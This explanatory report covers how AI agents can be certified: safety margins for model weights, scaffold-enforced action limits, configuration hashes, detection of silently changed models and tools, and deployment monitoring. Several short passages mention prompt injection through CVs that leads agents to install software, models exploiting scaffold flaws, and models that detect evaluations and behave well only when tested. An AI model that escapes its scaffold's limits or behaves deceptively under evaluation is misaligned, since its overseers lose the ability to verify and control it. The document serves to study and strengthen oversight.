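In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) recommend such a buffer and give Anthropic's rules at the time as an example. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the danger threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an overall success rate of only 5%.

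OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes another kind of margin. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

The size of g is hard to choose. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its safety policy in an October 2024 entry in the policy's change log. The original policy had mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish it, and its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but any customer could have used the missing techniques.

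### How much better can the same model get?

Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such improvements on a common scale. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Most techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some above 20.

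This was good evidence in 2023 that a test of the bare model could miss a lot, but a certifier can't use it to decide how large g should be. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have used benchmarks that favored the new technique. One of their formulas put the gain from fine-tuning and voting on a mathematics benchmark at 1.2 million, and they concede that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. Some of the techniques are also now built into models. Many models have a mode for step-by-step reasoning, so if a tester switches it on, the test already includes that gain.

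The measure works least well for agents. A bare model can't browse the web or run code, however much computation goes into training it, so C′ often has no meaningful value. Davidson and colleagues could estimate a gain for only one agent scaffold, on a coding benchmark that bare models can also attempt. The estimated gain was above 10, and the scaffold used about 80 times as much computation per task.

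More recently, *Frontier Lag* finds a median gap of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between the models that academic papers test and the best model available to the public. (An earlier version gave 10.85, the figure Starace cites.) This gap is not an estimate of g, though it is easy to mistake for one. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. For each of 12,668 papers, the gap is the score of the best public model at the time of testing minus the score of the best model in the paper. The median gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

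Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so *Frontier Lag* usually assumes they took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The assumption may inflate the larger figure, though researchers who record their dates may also take more care to test recent models.

Either way, the gap is between different sets of weights. A researcher who tested the best public model with a poor prompt and no tools would have a gap of zero, even if a better scaffold could double the model's score. The figure therefore can't serve as a safety margin for Larch 4.1.

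*Frontier Lag* also found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. A certifier can't assemble an upper limit from published scores if most papers omit even this.

### When developers assess a model again

As scaffolds improve, they use up the margin, so a certificate for weights needs a rule for when to retest them. No such certificate seems to be in general use, but the same problem applies to developers' safety policies and the EU code.

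According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, with enforcement from August 2026. METR (2025) used the code to outline a developer's framework, which includes safety margins and specific trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary under the code, is one example. Anthropic changed its approach between its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the US, CAISI can test models before release if their developers agree.

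| | What leads to a new assessment | Does a new scaffold, tool or larger budget count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk; also a check every six months on whether its most capable models need an updated report | Only if it materially affects the risk |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods | Yes, through the six-month rule |
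| Anthropic, 2026 | A report every three to six months; an earlier analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model | Not by itself |
| CAISI | An agreement with the developer | Only if the developer agrees to another test |

(Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods.)

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest answer for unchanged weights. Its six-month rule covered existing models as well as new ones, and it used calendar time because Anthropic had no measure of how much elicitation had improved. Anthropic was also open about the weak assumption in its argument. Testers had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so an unexpectedly better scaffold could make that judgement wrong even if everyone had followed the policy.

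The 2026 policy replaces this rule with regular reports on all of Anthropic's public models. These reports come at least every six months, so they should catch many improvements in scaffolds. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to retest older models for each report, so a report could repeat results from a weaker scaffold.

OpenAI accepts that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds keep improving. It gives further training, riskier uses or integrations in its own systems, and a serious incident as examples of reasons for a new assessment. An outside programmer might also publish a scaffold that doubles the model's success rate at breaking into networks. OpenAI's examples do not include this case, but its general rule for reassessment seems to cover it, since the original argument for accepting the risk relied on the lower success rate.

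The six-month check is less clear. OpenAI can skip an update if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed", and a lawyer could argue that the scaffold only revealed what the weights could already do. A better rule would refer to what people can now get the model to do, because an attacker can use an ability whether it is new or newly discovered.

OpenAI also has a separate policy for its most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the policy allows OpenAI to revisit an assessment when new data appear. A published scaffold could count as new data, but OpenAI would be allowed, not required, to reassess.

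Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 3.0 of it to September 2025. Google has signed the EU code, so it too has to use up-to-date elicitation, which can include adapting scaffolds and tools.

US testing gives the least protection against later changes. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary and notes that CAISI has no statutory power to compel tests. If a vendor connects a released model to a new tool, CAISI can't require a test of the combination.

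Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish a summary of their tests and safeguards with each model, and to update the summary if the model is "substantially modified". On a natural reading, a new scaffold does not modify the model, so the proposal would have the same gap.

### What a certificate for weights can support

Certifying the weights alone can't establish that a product will perform at or above a given level. If Larch 4.1 agrees with recruiters on 92.5% of applications in a test laboratory, that proves only that the weights can achieve this result with at least one scaffold. A recruiter wants to know how the model performs with the product's scaffold, because a poor scaffold can make an excellent model useless.

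The laboratory result still helps the vendor. It shows that the model is good enough for the job, so if the finished agent does badly, the vendor should look for the fault in its own software.

A certificate could also rank models, but less reliably than one might expect. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of rankings of underlying models at between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark, which is lower than for complete agents. Even unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. More scaffolds can help where more tasks can't. With k scaffolds and unlimited tasks, the reliability is

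R = A / (A + C/k),

where A again stands for the overall differences between models and C for their dependence on the scaffold. With the earlier invented values of 1 and 0.5, R rises from 0.67 for one scaffold to 0.80 for two and 0.91 for five. Someone who certifies weights should therefore test them in several scaffolds before adding more tasks.

Certifying an upper limit on what the weights can do works best when the model is far below a dangerous level of capability. If a small model can't break into even an undefended test network with the best available scaffold and a generous budget, adding a large safety margin to the limit doesn't restrict the developer, and one certificate can cover every product that uses the model.

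As models improve, there is less room for a margin. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Once a developer can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the case for safety must rely on filters, access controls and monitoring, which are not part of the weights.

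For some abilities, a limit that holds for the weights alone would also be too high to be useful. One example is identifying applicants, for which the screening agent has a 1% limit. Testers using strong elicitation would give Larch 4.1 a web search tool, and the model might then identify 60% of applicants (an invented figure). The certificate for Larch would have to set the limit above 60%, although the agent approved in January has no search tool and identifies hardly anyone. The certifier can support the 1% limit only by certifying, along with the model, that the agent has no search tool.

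### Fine-tuning and open weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model no longer matches the hash on the certificate, and the simplest rule is that the certificate does not cover it. But an upper limit is meant to protect people against misuse, and an attacker would still use an uncertified model. The limit is therefore much more useful if testers fine-tune the model as part of elicitation and leave a margin for better fine-tuning later.

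The cost of fine-tuning does little to deter it. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model that cost $50 million to train, about the figure they give for GPT-4, 0.01% is $5,000.

A developer that rents out access to its model can respond to a dangerous new technique after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers use a model and restrict risky features or access, which could allow a smaller safety buffer. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download can't do this for copies on other people's computers, and withdrawing the certificate wouldn't remove them. The safety buffer for open weights therefore has to allow for every scaffold, tool and fine-tuning method that people might use while copies exist.

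## Can certification attach to the scaffold or the whole deployed configuration?

The screening agent's 1% limit on identifying applicants holds only while the agent has no search tool. A certifier can confirm that the tool is absent by reading the scaffold's code, whichever model the agent uses, so it could certify the scaffold instead of the weights and let the model change. Another option is to certify everything that runs, including the model.

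### Limits that hold for any model

Because the scaffold carries out or refuses whatever the model requests, a certifier can establish several things about the screening agent without knowing which model is inside:

- The agent can use only the CV parser and the email tool.
- It can email only people who have applied.
- No email leaves before the recruiter approves it.
- A run stops after 50 steps.
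- The scaffold logs every tool call, and the model can't alter the log.

Let X(w, s) be the actions that an agent with weights w can carry out in set-up s, and let P be the permitted actions. The claim is then

X(w, s₀) ⊆ P for every w.

If a short piece of ordinary code checks each of the model's requests against the permitted list, the certifier can examine that code instead of testing hundreds of models. This can make a limit enforced by the scaffold easier to prove than an upper limit on the weights, which has to hold for every scaffold.

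None of these statements concerns capability. All five would still be true if the vendor replaced Larch with a program that recommended people at random. A scaffold certificate therefore can't support the 90% minimum for agreement with recruiters. It can't fully support the 1% limit either, because a newer model might recognise a well-known chief executive from an anonymised career history without searching.

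The certifier also has to separate the rules that the scaffold enforces from those it only passes on to the model. Whether the agent follows a system prompt instruction such as "never email anyone without approval" depends on the model, but a queue that holds every email until the recruiter clicks "approve" works with any model.

### One certificate for a whole platform

Certifying a scaffold is most attractive when many agents share it. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single internal platform. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate-like document for such platforms, called a Platform Baseline Profile. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit, and its first author used to run the US agency that supervises national banks.

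The document would set a ceiling for every agent on the platform. No agent could exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a defined check, and none could reach data outside its authorised context. Actions outside a stated set would have to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". The platform would also record what each session was able to do, so that an auditor could check it afterwards. Testers would attack the platform to look for a counterexample, since a single one would disprove the claim.

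Hsu and colleagues say that this document "attests to containment only" and doesn't show that any agent does good work. Each agent would still have its own profile, which would refer to the platform's for the shared controls. A breach of the platform's ceiling would void every profile that relied on it. That is the right rule, but it would give a bank with thousands of agents a strong reason to argue that an incident didn't count as a breach.

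### What limits on action leave out

An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. The screening agent is allowed to email applicants, so nothing in the scaffold prevents it from drafting an insulting rejection. Limiting an agent's actions protects people best when the permitted actions are few and easy to reverse. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes on roughly this basis, from reading and analysing, through contacting outsiders and moving money, to creating further agents.

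The claim that the limits hold "for every w" also assumes the software has no flaw a model could exploit. A certifier might attack the scaffold using Larch 4.1 and find no way around the limits, but this is weak evidence about a model that is much better at finding security holes. A scaffold certificate can remain valid after an ordinary model update, but it should expire when much stronger models become available.

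The approval step also depends on a person, because software can require the recruiter to click but can't ensure that they read what they approve. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its approval logs show. If reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others, the agent counts as one whose user approves every important action. If they approve everything by reflex, it counts as more autonomous, whatever its settings. The draft also suggests planting wrong but harmless proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This check would be especially useful after the higher step limit (E), when one run can fill the queue with 160 drafts.

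### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate for the whole agent. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The levels run from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user can only watch and press an emergency stop. The screening agent, whose recruiter approves each email, is at level 4.

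To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", similar to a safety case, arguing that the agent acts at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would then run its own private tests. It would issue the certificate as a digital document that other developers and agents could read.

A change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the examples of adding a tool that edits a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would have to repeat the procedure, though the outside body could speed it up for minor updates. They don't define "minor", so it is unclear whether a reworded prompt would need a few hours of checking or a few weeks.

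The suggested test also measures something slightly different from what the certificate is meant to certify. The tester first runs the agent without help from a user, then adds help until the agent reaches a pass mark. The amount of help needed determines the agent's level. Suppose the pass mark is 90%, and a rival screening agent scores 88% when the user only approves its actions and 93% when it can also ask the user for advice. The test puts it at level 3. If a better model raises the 88% to 91%, the agent moves to level 4, even though nobody has redesigned how it works with its user.

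The result therefore depends on capability, even though Feng and colleagues argue convincingly that autonomy is a separate design choice. The scaffold's code and the agent's logs would be more direct evidence for a certificate that promises a maximum level of autonomy.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues propose a more detailed profile for an individual agent. The profile is a claim that the agent works reliably within a boundary, which is defined by how autonomous the agent is, the setting in which it works, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The profile also lists "floors", pass-or-fail conditions where a good average score can't make up for a failure. In one of the draft's examples, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime fails if it invents a single fact in a report, however well it does otherwise.

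In both of the draft's worked examples, the profile is valid for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that would normally void a profile include:

- a new setting of use
- a kind of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for several agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or scaffold that can alter the behaviour that was tested.

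In another example, a vendor releases a new model version for a bank's payments agent. This type of change is on the list, so the bank suspends the profile until it has re-tested the agent, and the responsible committee sees this the same day.

Much of this would suit the screening agent. Web search, the missing sign-off and the newer Larch model would each void its profile. The reworded prompt is harder to classify, because any rewording can alter behaviour. Hsu and colleagues want to distinguish changes that void a profile from those that need only a partial re-test or have no effect. But they list which changes belong in each category as an open research question, and that is what a certifier most needs to know.

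Most profiles would not be certificates in the strict sense. At the lowest level of assurance, a company compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the middle level it runs the tests itself, and only at the highest level does an independent assessor run them. The draft reports no trial of the system and includes a plan to stop if profiles prove too expensive to produce. The profiles also leave out fairness, so an agent that began to reject foreign graduates unfairly could stay within its boundary.

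### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private scheme run by the startup AIUC, already certifies agents, and agents that score job candidates can qualify. A certificate usually covers specific products and lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer service agents. The certificate stays valid only if the quarterly technical tests continue.

The July 2026 text of the standard, which AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board, requires outsiders to test on this schedule for harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, unauthorised tool calls and any other serious risks that the company has defined for its agent. The screening agent's vendor could include the identification of applicants among those other risks. Agreement with recruiters doesn't fit any of these categories well, so the agent could pass every quarterly test while its agreement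 rate is below the 90% minimum.

The company handles changes between tests internally. Under one control, it decides which changes need formal approval and who must give it. The standard's examples are a change of model, a material change to the main prompt, added or removed guardrails, a change to the user's workflow, and any other change with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in test results. Under another control, the company tests such changes before deploying them. Neither control requires the company to tell AIUC or wait for an outside test, though AIUC's separate guidance on re-certification may require more.

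This is a sensible internal process, but it leaves gaps. A vendor that rewords its prompt every week makes about 13 changes between quarterly tests. A 10% fall would take the screening agent from 92.5% agreement to about 83%, so a company that adopted the example as its threshold could accept smaller but still serious losses without formal approval. Adding a tool isn't among the examples, although AIUC includes it in the list of material changes it recommends to banks.

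UL Solutions takes nearly the opposite approach in its AI safety certificate, which is separate from its management system certification. The certificate covers a software product and lasts three years, with annual surveillance. As in UL's other scheme, the customer reports changes and UL decides what they require, but here the customer must report every change to the product, and failing to report one invalidates the certificate. A vendor that changed its prompt weekly would have to send about 150 reports over the three years.

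A scheme for agents needs both UL's rule and AIUC's frequent tests. The rule should catch changes sooner if vendors obey it, while the tests can catch problems that a vendor didn't report or didn't know about.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

Under UL's terms, the customer pays for the assessment, and surveillance costs extra. UL limits its liability to the fees the customer has paid. Because UL also charges for further assessments, it has a financial reason to decide that a change requires one, but a customer that finds this too expensive can look for a less demanding certifier.

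In its own scheme, AIUC tests safeguards that it helped to put in place. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says that AIUC looks for gaps in a company's safeguards, helps the company close them and then runs the technical tests. An auditor such as Schellman next examines the evidence. The whole process typically takes four to eight weeks. Schellman fairly stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor.

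Lenny Zeltser's review, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the vendor chooses its auditor and that auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC itself accredits them, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on accredited certification bodies. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Updates to the agent make this worse, because each one gives a paid assessor another chance to please the customer by calling the change minor.

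### Objections to certifying the whole configuration

There are too many configurations to certify one by one. If a vendor lets customers switch ten optional tools on and off, a single customer can choose between 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before anyone edits a prompt. The obvious reply is to certify a range. If S is the set of allowed configurations, the minimum claim becomes

p(w, s) ≥ m for every (w, s) in S.

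It is easy to certify limits on an agent's actions across a range of tool combinations, because any action the agent can take with three of the ten tools it can also take with all ten. Performance is harder to certify, because an extra tool can raise or lower the agent's score. The certifier would have to test the combinations most likely to do badly, plus a random sample of the rest, and accept that some untested combination might do worse.

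Ranges also give vendors a reason to define the configuration loosely. If a certificate for "Larch 4.1 with two named tools" lapses at every update, a vendor will prefer one for "Larch models with suitable tools". AIUC-1 already leaves this choice to the vendor. Hsu and colleagues would require the description to include at least the model and its version, the scaffold and its settings, every tool, the agent's credentials, where it runs, who is responsible for it, and when the configuration was in force.

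A certifier can discourage loose definitions by requiring vendors to pay for tests of everything the definition covers, and by basing certification on the worst result. A vendor that wants the certificate to cover every Larch 4 model would have to pay to test each one. A claim about "suitable tools" would be impossible to certify under this rule, because nobody could list what to test.

A more serious objection is that the certificate would lapse constantly. Suppose a researcher finds that an applicant can plant instructions in a CV, and the vendor has a fix ready the same afternoon. If installing the fix voids the certificate, the vendor may delay it until the certifier has time to retest. Buyers would also come to ignore a certificate that lapsed every week.

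A scheme can reduce this problem by letting vendors install urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards, as long as the fixes only tighten a limit or block an attack. A plan approved in advance can cover routine changes. For other changes, the certifier can often repeat only part of the assessment. AI Assurance Lab, a university scheme for medical AI tools, decides after a change whether the tool needs a full reassessment or only a limited one.

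Small firms would pay the most per customer for re-testing. If a re-test costs $10,000 (an invented figure), a vendor with 300 customers pays about $33 per customer, while one with three pays more than $3,300. Waiting hurts small firms too, since a startup with one product may have nothing else to sell during a two-month assessment.

Hsu and colleagues would let companies use the cheapest level of assurance for low-risk agents, but at that level a company states only that "this is what we believe we have deployed". A small vendor could also build on a certified platform and share the cost of certifying its controls. This is probably the best answer, though it would make small vendors depend on large platform owners, and a flaw in one popular platform would affect every vendor using it.

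### Layered certificates

The strongest reply to the objections about cost and lapses is to keep separate evidence for the model, the scaffold and the deployment. For the screening agent, it might look like this:

- **Model:** Larch's developer, or an outside laboratory, tests the weights once for dangerous abilities, and every vendor relies on the result.
- **Scaffold:** A certifier checks the tool list, the approval queue, the step limit and the logging.
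- **Deployment:** A certifier runs the agreement and identification tests on the complete agent.

When something changes, only the evidence that depends on it needs renewing. If the vendor moves to Larch 4.2, the vendor needs new evidence about the model and the certifier must repeat both tests on the complete agent, but the scaffold checks remain valid. If the recruiter's employer removes the sign-off, the scaffold evidence lapses and someone must study the effect on applicants, but the agreement score remains valid.

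Parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, the laboratory might have approved Larch assuming that the developer's filters stay on, while the vendor's scaffold switches them off. Hsu and colleagues accept evidence about a model or product as an input to an agent's profile but never as a substitute for it, because interactions between the parts can change how the agent fails. Similarly, under UL's terms, certifying a product doesn't certify another product that contains it.

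Each piece of evidence therefore has to state its assumptions, and the deployment certificate has to confirm that all of them hold. The certificate also shouldn't claim more assurance than its weakest part has. Hsu and colleagues rate the assurance behind each of the profile's four parts and use the lowest rating as the overall one. Under this rule, a vendor that had only its tool permissions independently assessed, and asserted everything else itself, couldn't advertise the whole agent as independently verified.

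This arrangement saves less than it appears to when changes are frequent. Rewording a prompt doesn't affect the evidence about the model and the scaffold's limits, but it does affect the tests on the complete agent, which cost the most to repeat for every customer.

### The six changes compared

The table assumes that the weights certificate sets an upper limit based on strong elicitation, that the scaffold certificate covers only enforced limits on action, and that the configuration certificate names every part of the agent.

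| Change | Weights certificate | Scaffold certificate | Configuration certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reworded prompt | Stays valid | Stays valid | Lapses, or needs a partial re-test |
| B: web search | Stays valid | Lapses | Lapses |
| C: no sign-off | Stays valid | Lapses | Lapses |
| D: Larch 4.2 | Lapses | Stays valid | Lapses |
| E: 500 steps | Stays valid | Lapses | Lapses |
| F: altered CV parser | Stays valid | Stays valid | Should lapse, if anyone finds out |

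A certificate can correctly remain valid after a change. If testers gave Larch 4.1 a search tool and a generous budget, their upper limit already allows for web search and 500 steps. The scaffold certificate can remain valid after the move to Larch 4.2 because the new model is subject to the same approval queue. But a buyer could easily assume that either certificate covers more than it does. Neither would show that the new prompt had lowered agreement with recruiters, or that Larch 4.2 was worse at reading foreign qualifications.

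The configuration certificate covers all six changes, but it lapses even when a new prompt makes no difference. A recruiter needs this certificate because it is the only one of the three that can include both capability claims and the sign-off rule. The other two are useful mainly because they reduce the work of renewing it.

The altered parser (F) is a problem for all three. The configuration certificate has formally lapsed, but the vendor, the recruiter and the certifier may not know this and may continue to rely on it.

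## How can anyone check that the running agent is the approved one?

Five of the six changes to the screening agent, all except the altered CV parser (F), are fairly easy to find, but only if someone compares the running agent with a record of the one the certifier tested.

### A record of the approved configuration

A product name and version number aren't enough for this comparison, because a vendor can edit a prompt without changing either. A hash, a short code computed from a file, is more reliable because even a tiny edit changes it. The certifier can hash the system prompt, the scaffold's code and the list of tools with their descriptions, and record the permissions and step limit as plain values. Because the vendor only rents Larch 4.1, the certifier has to record the model by the name and version its developer gives.

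| Change | Entry that changes |
|---|---|
| A: reworded prompt | Hash of the system prompt |
| B: web search | Hash of the tool list, and probably of the scaffold's code |
| C: no sign-off | Permissions |
| D: Larch 4.2 | Model name and version |
| E: 500 steps | Step limit |
| F: altered CV parser | None, if the parser's description stays the same |

### Credentials tied to the configuration

A record of an agent's configuration has no effect if nobody checks it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the agent's access depend on the record. The credentials an agent needs to use an email system or a database, such as digital keys, would be tied to a hash of the system prompt, the model identifier, a digest (a combined hash) of the tools and the state of the agent's memory. If any of these changed, the credentials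 would stop working until someone authorised the agent again.

If the screening agent's vendor reworded the prompt, the email system would refuse the agent's requests until somebody approved the new version. This is stricter than relying on the vendor to report its changes. But checking the four items would catch only A, B and D. To catch C and E, the certifier would have to add the permissions and the step limit.

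Surapani and colleagues present this as a direction for research, not a working system. They compare it to a measured boot, in which a computer hashes its software as it starts so that another machine can check the hashes before trusting it. The hard part is deciding who computes the hashes. If the vendor's own server does it, a dishonest vendor could send January's hash while running June's prompt. Cheating would be much harder if the hashes came from hardware that the vendor can't alter, or if the customer ran the scaffold.

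*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a prototype that does something similar for individual tools. A gateway between the agent and its tools issues a signed credential for each tool, covering its description, the software behind it and an expiry date. Each call carries the credential for the description the model read, and the gateway rejects the call if the credential no longer matches. But if a tool runs on someone else's servers, the gateway would probably have to rely on the operator to report a new release.

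### Hosted models that change under the same name

Model developers often offer fixed version names so that customers can keep using the same model. Customers can't inspect the weights, but they can look for changes in the output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a company offers a model) from ten companies for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and requested a one-token reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only jumps far outside the usual variation.

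Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Anyone can download and hash those weights, but that hash doesn't prove what a hosting company is running.

No company confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Neither xAI nor Fireworks replied. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or serving software, so some of the 37 changes may not have affected answer quality.

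Checking one model every hour this way costs about $0.14 a year. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, return the probabilities that this method needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the model's replies. The method relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns only one of them. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and easily found such prompts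 on most of them.

The same paper cites a case that shows why checking the version name is not enough. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's responses worse without changing the model name a customer would have recorded. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A provider hiding a change could try to recognise these test prompts and answer them with the old model. A mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer would prevent this, but one such method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model. For now, the tests are best used as a warning that the model may have changed. If the screening agent's vendor sees a sudden change in Larch's output, the vendor still has to repeat the agreement test to find out whether the agent judges CVs differently.

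### Tools that change under the same name

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server, and a public registry lists thousands of them. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the 8,900 servers in the registry that had published more than one version. At least one silent change had occurred in 40.6% of them, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most silent changes were new descriptions, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name, and agents already using them would have received no notice. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

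Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much less change in the same registry. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had some change to their records, and only 3.3% had a new description. The two results are compatible because Bharti followed every server present at the start of each period, whereas Kraishan counted only servers that had published at least twice, over periods of up to eleven months. Bharti also found that the most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes, but a certifier who re-checked just the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

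Both studies cover what the registry publishes about a server, which doesn't include its tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools themselves across versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

A tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools came to return different results, although every recorded server version stayed the same. That count overstates the problem, because at least two of the seven report the weather forecast and air quality, which ought to change. An eighth tool, which lists directories, seemed to change only because the researchers' computer had changed.

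A CV parser is much easier to check in this way than a weather service, because the same CV should always produce the same record. The certifier could send the parser an invented CV every morning and compare the result with January's. This test would reveal change F within a day if the CV included a four-month job, but would miss it if every job had lasted for years. The certifier therefore needs a varied set of CVs, and will still miss changes that none of them triggers.

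### Memory and tools that the agent installs itself

Some agents change their own configuration as they work. If the screening agent kept notes between runs, the hash of its memory would change after every run. Under Surapani and colleagues' proposal, it would then need fresh authorisation each time, which would be impractical. The record could instead cover the rules for memory, such as what the agent may write down and how long it keeps it, and the notes themselves could be inspected periodically.

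Agents that install software are harder to check. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a coding agent that installs a package can then do anything the package can do. This can happen without any change to the list of tools. For example, an agent whose only tool is a command line can install a web scraper and run it from there. The record would also have to cover the software on the machine where the agent works.

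An attacker could exploit this by planting instructions that lead an agent to install something, expanding what the agent can do for the rest of the session. Surapani and colleagues ask whether agents should be able to extend themselves at all outside a sandbox (an isolated environment). For a certified agent, the simplest answer is no. The screening agent doesn't need to install anything, and its scaffold can block installations.

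### When a hash changes for no good reason

A hash shows that a prompt has changed but not whether the change matters, because correcting a comma alters the hash as completely as deleting the job requirements. Comparing hashes can also produce false alarms. Bharti compared 781 stored hashes with newly computed ones and got 34 mismatches where nothing had changed, because surrounding spaces had been removed from the text before computing the stored hashes but not the new ones.

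Agreed formatting rules would prevent that kind of mistake, but they can't identify every harmless edit to a prompt, because even a comma can sometimes change a model's answer.

A car's RXSWIN has the opposite weakness, because it stays the same if the maker wrongly judges that an update doesn't affect the approval. A scheme for agents could combine the two, as vehicle regulation does with its register. Each certificate would have an approval number, and a register would list the hash of every version approved under it. When the vendor corrects a comma, it would record why the old tests still apply, or run the tests the change plan requires, and then add the new hash under the same number. Credentials would work for any version in the register. If the running agent's hash isn't in the register, nobody has yet judged whether the approval covers that version, and the agent would lose its access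 until somebody does.

The register would also list every edit that the vendor considered harmless, and auditors could re-test a sample of them. For changes to shared parts, Hsu and colleagues would require agent platforms to map which agents depend on which components, so that a new version of one tool affects only the agents that use it.

### Monitoring the agent in use

Hashes can't reveal a change on someone else's servers, so a certifier also needs to monitor the agent's behavior after approval. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports what CAISI learned about such monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and its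 large-scale effects. It concludes that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage.

Several of the difficulties they list would affect the screening agent. Drift is hard to detect. Logs are spread across different systems: the vendor has the scaffold's logs, Larch's developer has the model's, and the parser company has its own. Tracing one wrongful rejection back to the parser might require all three. Companies share little information about incidents and model components. Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour as a difficulty, and note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. This is a good reason to monitor real use, since a model could behave well only during tests.

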